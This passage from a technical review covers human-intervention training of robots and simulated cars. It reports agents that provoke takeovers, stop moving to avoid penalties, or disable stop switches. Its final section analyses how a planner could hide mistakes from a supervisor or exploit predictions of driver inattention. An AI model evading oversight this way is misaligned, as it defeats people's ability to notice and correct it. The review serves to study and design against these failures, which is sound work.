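| RIFT | Under 1% | 79% | 20% | Under 0.01 | 4.8 |

RIFT keeps the earlier policy's four-to-one preference for the long route over standing still. It therefore does much better than RLIF, but slightly worse than the earlier policy. The supervisor often stopped runs on the short route, but the completed runs there were valuable enough to make up for the stops.

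This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers overrides but not task reward. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's best policy has fewer overrides than the earlier policy, unless the earlier policy already had as few as possible. The proof assumes that:

- the agent can represent every possible policy, including random mixtures of actions;
- the training finds the exact optimum;
- the chance of an override depends only on the current situation and action.

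A further result is that the earlier policy acts as a reward among the behaviours that avoid overrides. This result requires that at least one policy avoids overrides entirely and that the earlier policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Neural networks and human supervisors meet such conditions only approximately.

The paper also limits how much task reward RIFT can lose compared with the best policy that avoids overrides:

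average loss per step ≤ 2ε + log(number of actions)

Here ε is the largest difference between the true reward of an action and log π₀(a|s), the reward that the earlier policy implies. This is a weak limit. If rewards vary by at most 1 from step to step, it is not useful once there are three or more actions, because log 3 is already about 1.1. The paper also proves that no rule for choosing among the policies that avoid overrides can be right for every task.

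### How RIFT performed

The evidence that RIFT improves task performance therefore comes from experiments. The table shows the lander's success rate when it flew without a supervisor after training. The supervisors in these tests compared the values of actions across the whole flight.

| Simulated supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Steps in 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
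| Steps in 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Would stop 80% of runs without cause | 47% | 92% |
| Would stop 99% of runs without cause | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

Most of the RLIF figures are uncertain by about 15 to 25 percentage points either way, but the differences are still large in every row except the one with needless stops in 99% of runs. Needless stops do more harm than missed ones because they end the flight before the learner can see what would have come next.

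RIFT also coped when the supervisor stopped descents that even a skilled pilot would make. It learned to approach the ground more slowly than either the skilled pilot or the earlier policy, and it sometimes circled back to try again after a failed landing. But when the supervisor reacted only to the lander's horizontal motion, some of RIFT's landers crashed because the supervisor had never stopped them for descending too fast.

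The earlier policy has to contain useful information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues trained one such policy on the override penalties alone. It succeeded almost half the time, but RIFT barely improved it because both had learned from the same information.

All the supervisors were simulated and could only make emergency stops. The RLIF in these tests was the same software with ω set to 0. It had no human recovery moves to learn from, whereas Luo and colleagues' real arm did, and their operator stepped in when the robot seemed to be doing badly. These differences may explain why RLIF did so much better on the real peg than on the simulated lander.

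One experiment also shows that software can easily penalize overrides by accident. Pronovost and colleagues set the override penalty to zero but recorded each stop as the end of the task. The agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed, because ending the task cut off all later reward. Kendall and colleagues used this effect deliberately to train their car. RIFT's software avoids it by continuing to count the estimated value of the situation that follows a stop.

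### Competence, inactivity and evasion

A fall in overrides indicates competence if the robot also completes more of its task without help. Researchers have observed this on real machines, including Kendall and colleagues' car and Luo and colleagues' arm. Zhang and colleagues make the test stricter by counting every real-world attempt with an override as a failure, so the operator's help cannot improve the robot's score.

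If overrides and completed tasks both fall, the robot may have become inactive or started avoiding the difficult part of its job. The clear examples are from simulation, such as the lander and a car in Li, Peng and Zhou's work that stopped moving.

The most direct remedy is to reward completing the task as well. Zhang and colleagues give +10 for success and −1 for each override. On real robots they also subtract 0.05 per step, so 20 idle steps lose as much reward as one override. With the same +10 and −1, the delivery robot would average 4.5 on the short route and would no longer gain by standing still.

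A task reward doesn't help if the agent fails to learn from it. In a simulated box-arranging task, Zhang and colleagues limited how strongly large errors could change the value function, which slowed learning from the +10 task reward. The robot committed fewer safety violations but made too little progress, and its success rate fell by 30.7%.

Evasion is harder to detect, because overrides become less frequent while the robot keeps making mistakes where the supervisor can't see or stop them. A penalty method can give the robot a reason to do this, since a mistake that nobody notices brings no penalty. Agents in small simulated worlds have learned to disable a switch that would stop them. Kendall, Luo, Zhang and their colleagues report no evasion by their real robots, but they did not design their experiments to look for it. An arm fixed to a table also has little chance to evade an operator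 who controls it with a mouse.

If the operator's view is partly blocked, as in the USB task, the robot could more easily avoid overrides by learning to make its mistakes where the operator cannot see them. To detect this, testers would need a second camera with a clear view and a count of all the robot's mistakes, including those that didn't lead to an override.

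## Why agents provoke takeovers or stop moving

An override can also raise an agent's reward, because the person who takes over often does the job better. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor can now steer it by remote control. The robot receives an average reward of 8 per run when it drives unaided. If it steers towards the kerb, the supervisor takes over and completes the delivery, for a reward of 10. If the learning method attributes that reward to the robot's choice to steer towards the kerb, it assigns that choice a value of 10, and the robot makes it more often. The designer can remove the gain by subtracting a penalty of more than 2 from the reward for each takeover.

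The gain of 2 is the difference in skill between the supervisor and the robot, so it is largest early in training. It would disappear if the robot learned to drive as well as the supervisor, but a robot that keeps steering towards the kerb gets little practice at driving.

"Provoking" describes this learned behaviour and doesn't imply intent. Li and colleagues, whose simulated car drove off the edge of the road, write that an agent can learn to "deliberately abuse" human help. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, write that the agent "deceives" the guardian that protects it. But their software only estimates the values of actions and has no model of what the supervisor thinks. Some of these estimates were high because a competent supervisor took over afterwards.

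### How the person's success reaches the wrong action

In theory, Q-learning should avoid this problem, because overrides do not change the values it settles on. A robot at the kerb would learn that its own actions there lead to a collision and that steering back leads to a delivery, so it could then steer back by itself.

However, the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. A reliable supervisor prevents this by taking over at the kerb every time. The data then contain only the person's actions at the kerb, and the neural network has to estimate the value of the robot's own actions there without data on them. If it generalises from the person's successes, the estimate is too high. Both driving systems above use off-policy methods related to Q-learning, and both learned to provoke takeovers when nothing discouraged it.

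Real robot arms face a similar risk. In HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues used to insert memory cards and assemble a shelf, an image classifier gives the same reward when the task looks complete, whether the robot or the operator completed it. The software also stores the operator's actions twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience, and draws half of every training batch from each store. At least half of each batch therefore comes from steps under human control.

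Suppose a robot with a bad grip on a memory card would succeed alone in one attempt out of ten, but the operator always takes over and finishes the job. Every recorded attempt with that grip ends in success, so the value function learns to rate the grip close to 1 instead of 0.1. For this reason, Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that end in success. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If the operator only fixes the grip and lets go, the data also record how often the robot then fails to insert the card.

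With this approach, their robots reached 100% success on every task, most after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that existing methods, including HIL-SERL, still leave the credit problem unsolved because they train on every step in the same way. A successful attempt that needed an intervention contains both good and bad steps, and uniform training gives some of the credit to the bad ones.

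### HACO's three objectives

Li and colleagues' method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), uses no task reward. The car learns only from when a person takes over and what the person then does. Training looks for a policy π that maximises

expected value of Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

The first term is a "proxy" value that stands in for the missing reward. Whenever the person takes over, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the car had chosen:

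minimise Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)

As before, a_n is the car's action and a_h is the person's. Ordinary value updates, without the reward term, then spread these values to earlier steps.

The second term, the entropy H(π), measures how varied the policy's actions are. It encourages the car to try many of the actions the person allows. Without this term, the car would seldom reach the situations with high proxy values, and those values could not spread.

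The third term, the expected total of future charges for takeovers, discourages the car from relying on the person. The charge for a takeover is

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| × |a_h|)

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration.

| Car's action | Person's action | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Left 0.4, accelerate 0.3 | Left 0.3, accelerate 0.4 | 0.04 |
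| Right 0.5, accelerate 0.5 | Left 0.5, accelerate 0.5 | 1 |
| Right 0.5, accelerate 0.5 | Left 0.5, brake 0.5 | 2 |

The formula is meant to deal with late reactions. By the time the person takes the wheel, the car may already be steering back towards the road. A flat penalty of 1 would punish that sensible action, but the cosine penalty is close to 0 because the person steers the same way. In the earlier example of the slipping cup, the arm would get almost no penalty for lowering the cup if the person also lowered it. But the bad grip that caused the problem would go unpenalized too, because the formula doesn't identify which earlier action was at fault.

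The penalty also does not depend on how strong the actions are. If the car brakes gently when only hard braking would prevent a crash, the penalty is 0 because the car's action and the human's point in the same direction.

HACO penalizes the agent only for the first step of each takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the action that triggers the takeover is the one that went against the person's wishes. After that, the person is driving and the agent's actions have no effect. If HACO penalized every step, a 50-step takeover could bring 50 times the penalty of a brief touch of the wheel, even though the person decides how long to keep control.

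### What the cars did without the right charge

Li and colleagues trained HACO in the MetaDrive driving simulator, where a person supervised with a steering wheel and pedals. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person controlled the car for about 8,300 of them. The car then reached its destination in 83% of unsupervised tests across 50 unfamiliar driving scenes. Intervention-weighted regression succeeded in 64% and HG-DAgger in 4%, each with 50,000 steps of data.

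The researchers removed or changed parts of HACO and repeated the test. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) later ran the same comparisons on an extended version of HACO that also penalizes the car for disturbing the traffic behind it.

| Version | HACO, success | HAIM-DRL, success | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83% | 85% | Drives to its destination |
| No charge for takeovers | 0% | 2% | Drives straight at the road boundary |
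| Flat charge of 1 | 0% | 2% | Stays where it started |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 40% | 40% | Less reliable driving |

The results for the full methods are averages of three runs. Each altered version ran only once, with one human supervisor, as did HG-DAgger and intervention-weighted regression. A single run can fail for many reasons, so the exact percentages mean little. *HAIM-DRL* also may not be an independent repeat, because both papers report 39.7% for fewer, longer takeovers, and their other figures for the altered versions are very close.

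Peng and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence that penalizing takeovers matters. They replaced the human supervisor with a trained driving policy. Without a limit on takeovers, the car again headed for the road boundary, and its success rate was 0% across five runs. With the limit, its success rate was 85%. The provocation seen in HACO is therefore unlikely to have come from just one unusual run or supervisor.

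There is less evidence about the car that stopped moving. Li and colleagues suggest that late interventions applied the fixed penalty to the wrong actions, so the car could not learn to drive correctly. HACO also has no reward for reaching the destination, so nothing directly offsets the penalties that come with moving. The single run cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even the full version of HACO drove more cautiously than cars trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Supervisors usually slow a car down to rescue it, and the car learned from them to drive slowly and give way often at junctions. Reducing the penalty for takeovers would not remove this caution, because it comes from the corrections. In one trip plotted by Huang and colleagues, the HACO car stopped three times, while the car trained with their own method stopped once, at a roundabout where it had to give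 way.

The 83% figure also depends on the test. In another simulator, CARLA, HACO succeeded on 35% of trips in an unfamiliar town, the same as a conventional method trained on over 60 times as much data. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that HACO succeeded only 14% of the time in a version of MetaDrive with keyboard controls. All three of HACO's developers also worked on that study, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the low rate.

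### How large the charge should be

The delivery robot's penalty of 2 is based on the assumption that trying to drive properly never leads to a takeover. But a robot that is still learning makes mistakes, and it is also penalized for the takeovers they cause. Suppose the robot still averages a reward of 8 per run when it tries to drive properly, but the supervisor has to take over in half of those runs.

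| Charge per takeover | Drive properly | Steer at the kerb | Stand still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | Steer at the kerb |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7 | 0 | Steer at the kerb |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0 | Drive properly |
| 20 | −2 | −10 | 0 | Stand still |

The penalty for a takeover now has to be between 4 and 16. Below 4, the robot gains by provoking takeovers, and above 16, it does best by not moving. Both limits shift as the robot improves, and the designer rarely knows them in advance.

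Peng and colleagues let the software find the charge. The designer sets a limit C on the number of steps per trip that the guardian may control, and training solves

maximise expected value of [total reward − λ × (steps under the guardian's control − C)]

where λ is the charge for each step. The software raises λ while the guardian is in control too often and lowers it when the guardian is needed less than the limit allows.

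In the delivery example, suppose the limit is one takeover in ten runs, the charge starts at 0, and each round of training adds half of the excess. A robot that provokes a takeover in every run exceeds the limit by 0.9, so the charge rises by 0.45 per round and reaches 2.25 after five rounds. If proper driving needs no takeovers, the robot now does better by driving properly, and it switches. The charge then falls by 0.05 per round. After six more rounds it is 1.95, and the robot again does better by steering at the kerb.

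Peng and colleagues found that training with this simple rule was highly unstable, so they made the penalty also respond to the current excess and how quickly it was changing, as many industrial controllers do. This raised the success rate from 67% to 85%.

The car receives the same penalty for every step under the guardian's control, whatever action it chose. In HACO, a car given a flat penalty never moved, but this guardian has no reaction time. It checks each action before the car carries it out and takes control if the expert policy would be very unlikely to choose that action. The penalty therefore applies to the action that caused the intervention.

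The guardian also steps in when the car drives inefficiently, much as the delivery robot's supervisor objects to idleness, so the car cannot avoid the penalty by standing still. This may explain why the car still reached 79% success when the researchers set the task reward to zero.

Another way to limit both problems is to restrict what the agent can change. *Res-HIL* freezes a policy trained by imitation and uses reinforcement learning to adjust only a correction added to the policy's actions. If that correction is small, the robot should have less room to learn to provoke takeovers or stop moving.

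### Assigning values instead of rewards

Designers could reward the person's actions instead of penalizing takeovers. In a preliminary experiment for their 2025 paper, Peng and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for each step under human control. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that people would always take over, and it learned nothing useful no matter how much they helped.

They could not balance this with a reward of −1 for the agent's rejected actions. A value update requires the situation that an action led to, but the car never carried out the rejected actions, so nobody knows where they would have led. Trying them on a real road to find out could be dangerous.

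Their method, proxy value propagation, sets the values directly. During a takeover, it trains the value function to give +1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent's:

minimise (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

Rewards add up over time, so under the failed scheme a 20-step takeover could bring a total reward of up to 20. With fixed values, a long takeover is worth no more than a short one. Some of the +1 assigned to the person's action still spreads to the steps before the takeover, but the agent can get that value by choosing the same action itself. The action that made the person step in has a value of −1.

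In the keyboard test where HACO reached 14%, this method reached 86%, and the person controlled the car for 37% of the training steps. The method reached only 22% when the researchers stopped values from spreading to other steps, so some backward spread is useful because it helps the car learn which situations to aim for. But the method assumes that people always demonstrate the right action, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor corrections damage learning.

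### Two value functions in Q-OIL

The *Q-OIL* algorithm of Teegavarapu and colleagues adds a bonus for human control to an ordinary task reward, which determines whether the person's actions were good. As takeovers become rarer, steps with a bonus make up less of the data, so the bonus has less influence.

To stop the bonus from encouraging takeovers as the +1 reward did, *Q-OIL* trains two value functions, or "critics":

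Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy chooses actions with high values of Q_opt, the optimistic critic. But Q_opt takes the value of the next situation from Q_task, which never includes a bonus, so each bonus counts only for the step that received it.

In the following three-step example, the robot steers towards the kerb, the person steers back, and the person completes the delivery for a reward of 1. The bonus is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. For simplicity, we calculate the values assuming that the recorded actions follow.

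| Step | Task critic | Single critic with bonus | *Q-OIL*'s optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot steers at the kerb | 0.81 | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 2. Person steers back | 0.90 | 1.85 | 1.40 |
| 3. Person completes the delivery | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With a single critic, step 2 is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.50 = 1.85, and step 1 is worth 0.9 × 1.85 = 1.67. If the robot could instead drive straight on and deliver one step sooner by itself, that would be worth 0.90. The single critic therefore ranks the kerb higher, by 1.67 to 0.90. *Q-OIL* ranks driving straight on higher, by 0.90 to 0.81, and still gives extra value to the person's actions in steps 2 and 3.

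Teegavarapu and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching its goal. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal, and the agent found an efficient route. They then tried bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulated robot tasks with simulated supervisors. With one critic, the success rate fell as the bonus grew, but with two it stayed stable over the whole range.

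The second critic stops the bonus from flowing back to earlier steps, but not the task reward. If the person earns 10 where the robot would earn 8, the task critic can still overvalue steering towards the kerb, for the same reason that long rescues mislead HIL-SERL. A neural network also spreads the bonus to steps that resemble the person's, which may include some from just before a takeover.

On a real robot arm, *Q-OIL* learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the comparison methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two arms, and compared it with a method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning without a bonus.

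| Task | Measure | Without bonus | *Q-OIL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Success, 30 attempts | 0% | 50% |
| | Training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Success, 10 attempts | 30% | 70% |
| | Training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

In the backpack task, the operator took over 17 times during training with *Q-OIL* and 36 times without the bonus. A robot that had learned to provoke takeovers would probably have needed more help and done worse alone, so the results are encouraging. The difference in the coffee task could still be due to chance, because each method had only ten attempts. The researchers tested the single critic only in simulation, so we don't know whether a real robot trained that way would provoke its operator.

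## Predicting overrides and asking for help

The methods described so far learn from an override after it happens. With enough records of past overrides, software can estimate when the next one is likely. A robot can use that estimate to choose a better action or to call a person in time. Designers can also forecast where the robot is heading and train it for situations it has not reached yet.

### A robot that plans around disengagements

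In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) taught a small wheeled robot to drive on pavements. A person followed it with a remote control and switched off its autonomy when it hit something or strayed into the street or a driveway. They then steered it back to the pavement and switched the autonomy on again.

The researchers trained a neural network on these records. It takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands, and gives the probability of a disengagement at each step of the plan. To drive, the software tries thousands of sequences in the network and picks the one with the lowest cost:

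cost = Σ [ P(disengagement at this step) + α × (steering command − desired heading)² ]

Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80 for the next three steps if the robot goes straight, and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 if it veers left. With α = 0, the costs are 1.15 and 0.30, so the robot veers left. It carries out only the first command, then takes a new image and plans again.

The second term lets an operator give directions at junctions. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to 0, which left avoiding disengagements as the robot's only objective. With a similar objective, the simulated lunar lander learned never to land. The pavement robot was less able to idle because the planner controlled only its steering and could not stop it.

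The data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres. The researchers trained three methods on this data and tested each on 2.3 km of new pavement.

| Method | Average metres before a disengagement |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, −1 per disengagement | 2.0 |
| Imitation | 13.4 |
| LaND | 87.5 |

The reinforcement learning method was a reconstruction of the one Kendall and colleagues used for their car. Its low score is weak evidence about the original method, because Kahn and colleagues did not have the original code and trained their version on a fixed data set.

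LaND also improved with more data. On another 1.3 km of pavement, it averaged 101 metres before a disengagement, and 218 metres after further training on data from the same stretch. Disengagements fell from about 13 to about 6, which could be due to chance. The retest used the same pavement, so it also doesn't show that the robot would do better elsewhere.

### Predicting disengagements in cars

In cars, researchers have mostly studied such predictions as a way to warn the driver. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used three months of data from BMW research cars. They trained a network on up to ten seconds of data from before each disengagement, including the car's motion and the number of objects it had detected. The network predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

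*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) added camera images and the car's planned path. The combined model predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead and raised a false alarm in under 15% of uneventful sequences. Seven seconds is a useful warning, since the operator in the Tempe crash looked up one second before the crash.

But even a modest false alarm rate is a problem when disengagements are rare. Suppose one sequence in 200 ends in a disengagement. Of 10,000 sequences, 50 would end in one, and the model would correctly predict 43 of those. It would also raise nearly 1,500 false alarms, or about 35 for each correct warning, so a driver would probably soon ignore its warnings.

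Takeovers by ordinary drivers seem much harder to predict. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected video, vehicle data and route information from 173 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. It tested how well the same type of model could predict whether a takeover would happen within three seconds, with and without data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering. The table gives the average precision in each case; a perfect model scores 1.

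| Information available to the model | Random guessing | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the driver's pedals and steering | 0.120 | 0.478 |
| Excludes them, and ends at least a second before the driver acts | 0.035 | 0.056 |

Most of the models' apparent ability to predict takeovers came from detecting ones that had already begun. Video of the driver and the road barely helped, and the best model without driver inputs scored only 0.070. If drivers tolerated one false alarm per hour, such models would catch at most 2% of takeovers.

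One reason may be that many takeovers are unrelated to mistakes by the car. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) sorted 16,446 takeovers by what was happening on the road. About 60% accompanied a turn, lane change, or stop at a traffic light or sign. A camera cannot show that the driver plans to turn at the next junction.

Wang and Zhou also studied a narrower case, in which the car was closing in on the one ahead. They measured "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap. At 4 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres, looming is 0.10 per second. If a human driver would have slowed enough to reduce it to 0.09, the excess is 0.01. Each additional 0.01 of excess raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. This fits the idea behind *MILE* that people compare the machine's behaviour with what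 they would do themselves. But adding the excess to a model that already included looming improved it only slightly. The chance that the model ranked a moment before a takeover above an ordinary one rose from 75.6% to 76.5%.

The BMW and *BATON* results suggest that it is easier to predict when a system under test will get into difficulty than when a particular customer will decide to take over. The results are not directly comparable, though, because the cars, drivers and measures all differ.

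### Extending a correction into the future

A forecast of the robot's path can also help it learn more from each correction. If a supervisor steps in early, the car never enters the dangerous stretch ahead, so the data contain no examples of what to do there. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with forecast situations:

1. Once a second, the software calculates where the car will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and shows this path to the supervisor.
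2. If the path leads to a crash, the supervisor takes over, and the policy learns to imitate the correction.
3. The software takes the first L situations on the forecast path and records for each that the person's action is better than the car's.
4. Training makes the person's action more likely than the car's in all of these situations.

For each forecast situation s̃, training minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [log π(a_h|s̃) − log π(a_n|s̃)] )

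where a_h is the person's action, a_n is the car's, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. With β = 1, σ(…) is simply the person's share of the two probabilities. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.2 and its own 0.6, the share is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.29. The researchers used β = 0.1, which makes these differences smaller.

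The method assumes, without asking the person, that they would make the same correction in every forecast situation. Suppose the car is heading for a barrier on the right and the person steers left. Steering left is still correct a few steps further along the forecast path, but ten steps further the car may have passed the barrier, and steering left could take it into oncoming traffic.

A small L therefore leaves dangerous situations out of the training data, and a large L adds wrong advice. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy's shortfall compared with the human is at most proportional to

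√(training error + label error) + coverage gap

Raising L extends each correction for longer. This increases the label error, which is how far the copied corrections differ from what the person would do. It also reduces the coverage gap, which is how far the training situations differ from those the policy gets into by itself. The best setting in the driving tests was L = 4, which extends each correction by 0.4 seconds.

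With a real person supervising a simulated car for 10,000 steps, about 12 minutes, the results were:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |

Proxy value propagation reached 86% in its developers' test, so this short training may have disadvantaged it. A test with a simulated supervisor gives better evidence for the forecast situations. The full method succeeded in 81% of trips, compared with 42% when the policy only imitated the corrections. A simple forecast that treated all other road users as stationary worked almost as well, at 78%.

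All these tests took place in simulation, and a one-second forecast can be too short on a real road. In the earlier example, a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop, even with hard braking. The forecast covers only the next 20 metres, so by the time it shows a collision, the supervisor can no longer prevent it.

### When a robot should ask

Someone still has to watch the screen throughout this training. If a robot can detect when it needs help, that person can do something else until it signals for help. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports that a driving model's failures are easier to predict than the correct driving decision. A car could therefore detect that a junction is difficult even if it can't handle it.

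When the robot should ask depends on the costs. Suppose a failure costs 50, a call for help costs 2, and the person always prevents the failure. If the chance of failure is *p*, carrying on costs 50*p* on average, so the robot should ask when

50p > 2, or p > 4%

If the designer also adds a penalty of 8 per request, the agent loses 10 each time it asks, so it asks only when *p* exceeds 20%. With a 15% chance of failure, it carries on at an expected loss of 7.5, although the loss from asking would be only 2 without the added penalty. The threshold also rises if the person sometimes arrives too late.

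| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Help always prevents the failure | 4% | 20% |
| Help prevents half of failures | 8% | 40% |

A penalty for takeovers, as in RLIF or HACO, can therefore discourage the agent from asking for help if it also applies to help the agent requests. But the penalty may be necessary to stop the agent from provoking takeovers. A designer can avoid this conflict by letting separate software decide when to ask and penalizing that software only for the effort the help takes.

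The person also needs time to act, so a request that arrives just as the danger becomes obvious may be too late. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to a collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

### Asking about unfamiliar and risky situations

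Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let a robot ask for two reasons. One is novelty. The software trains several policies on different samples of the human data and measures how much their actions disagree. Strong disagreement suggests that the data contain little guidance for the situation. The other is risk:

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here Q estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. A robot can be likely to fail even in a familiar situation, for example when it has to fit a ring over a peg with little room for error.

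The robot asks for help when either measure exceeds its threshold. It takes back control once its own action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, so that control does not keep switching back and forth.

Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds by a budget instead of by costs. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks when novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of past situations. The budget is easy to set, but it ignores how dangerous those situations are. If the chance of failure exceeds 4% in a tenth of all situations, the robot asks in too few of them. If failures become very rare everywhere, it still asks about the 1% that rank highest for novelty or risk.

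The risk measure also can't simply replace *p* in the cost rule, because it isn't a probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 100 steps has a Q of about 0.37 and so a risk of 0.63. A robot can still use the measure to rank situations.

In a simulated ring-and-peg task, robots trained with *ThriftyDAgger* succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to step in. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure reduced *ThriftyDAgger*'s successes to 49. But *ThriftyDAgger* also collected about twice as many human actions per attempt as HG-DAgger, which probably accounts for some of its lead. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, *ThriftyDAgger* succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

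The benefit was clearest when one person supervised several robots. In a simulation, ten participants each supervised three robots. With *ThriftyDAgger*, they played a memory card game until a robot asked for help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing, and the robots completed 5.1.

### Asking when a person would step in

Unfamiliarity does not always match a person's judgement of when to intervene. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows this in a simulated drive. When the car in front suddenly turns, the disagreement between policies stays low, although the supervisor wants to intervene. Later, the disagreement triggers a request for help on a bend that the car is handling well.

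The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns to predict interventions. An expert supervises the first two drives in full. The software then trains a value function to give −1 to the expert's action and +1 to the agent's action wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. Ordinary value updates spread these numbers to earlier steps, so the car can ask for help before it reaches the difficult spot. It asks when the value is in the top 5% of values for situations it has driven through.

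With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM reached 82% success in simulated driving, compared with 58% for *ThriftyDAgger* and 84% for the expert itself. However, the expert was a trained policy that intervened whenever the agent's action differed too much from its own, which is the rule AIM learns. The researchers did not test AIM with people, who often tolerate a different action if it does no harm. Hoque and colleagues had already objected to this kind of rule because the same difference can be harmless while a gripper moves through empty space but ruin an attempt while it closes on an object.

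### Handing the timing to a learned agent

*UniIntervene++* gives the timing of interventions to a second learning agent, the scheduler. At each decision point, the scheduler can let the robot's policy continue, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a scripted program for the task. It learns from

task reward − price of any automated help − charge for the time taken

This works like the asking threshold, except that the scheduler learns from experience when help is worth using. A scheduler that always chose reliable help would never detect improvements in the policy, so the software regularly runs the policy without automated help for a short period. If the robot makes good progress in several of these tests in a row, the periods become longer.

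On five tasks with a real robot arm, the method averaged 89.7% success, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. But human and automated help together controlled it for 56% of the steps, so most of the reduction in human control came from replacing human help with automated help. Success fell to zero on both tasks tested without the scripted program.

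On one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%. This is good evidence that the robot needed less help because it had improved.

The scheduler cannot request human help, because the options it chooses from do not include human takeover, which remains a safety measure. The operator controls the robot far less often but still has to watch for danger.

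### Using predictions to escape notice

A robot that plans around predicted overrides can have the same incentive for evasion as one that is penalised for them. Leaving aside needless interventions,

P(override) = P(mistake) × P(the person notices and steps in)

Hiding a mistake lowers the second factor. Suppose a robot arm can put a glass on an open shelf or behind a cupboard door.

| | Chance of a mistake | Share that the person stops | Chance of an override |
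|---|---|---|---|
| Open shelf | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Behind the door | 10% | 20% | 2% |

A planner that minimises predicted overrides, as LaND's does, chooses the cupboard, while one that minimises predicted mistakes chooses the shelf. The first planner needs no information about the supervisor, because a camera image of the door is enough to predict fewer overrides.

LaND's robot had little opportunity for this, since its supervisor walked close behind it and could easily see it leave the pavement. But Kahn and colleagues measured only disengagements, so their results could not include mistakes the supervisor missed. The results for the surgical robot and the arm in *UniIntervene++* are better evidence of real improvement, because the researchers counted completed tasks.

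The risk grows if the software also has information about the person. *DeepTake* (2020) used data from the vehicle, wearable sensors and a survey to predict whether a driver would take over (96% accuracy), how quickly (93%) and how well (83%). The predictions are meant to make takeovers safer, but a driving policy trained to avoid overrides could use them to learn to attempt risky manoeuvres when the driver was likely to react slowly. The poor results in Wang and colleagues' *BATON* tests suggest that predicting the exact moment of a takeover is still difficult, but data on whether the driver was looking at the road would be enough to help such a policy a lot.

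Designers can make evasion less likely by having the software predict task failures, as *ThriftyDAgger* does, instead of human reactions. If the software does predict human reactions, they can use the prediction only to call for help, as AIM does. AIM's policy learns by imitation and isn't rewarded for a low predicted chance of intervention, whereas LaND uses the prediction directly to choose its actions.

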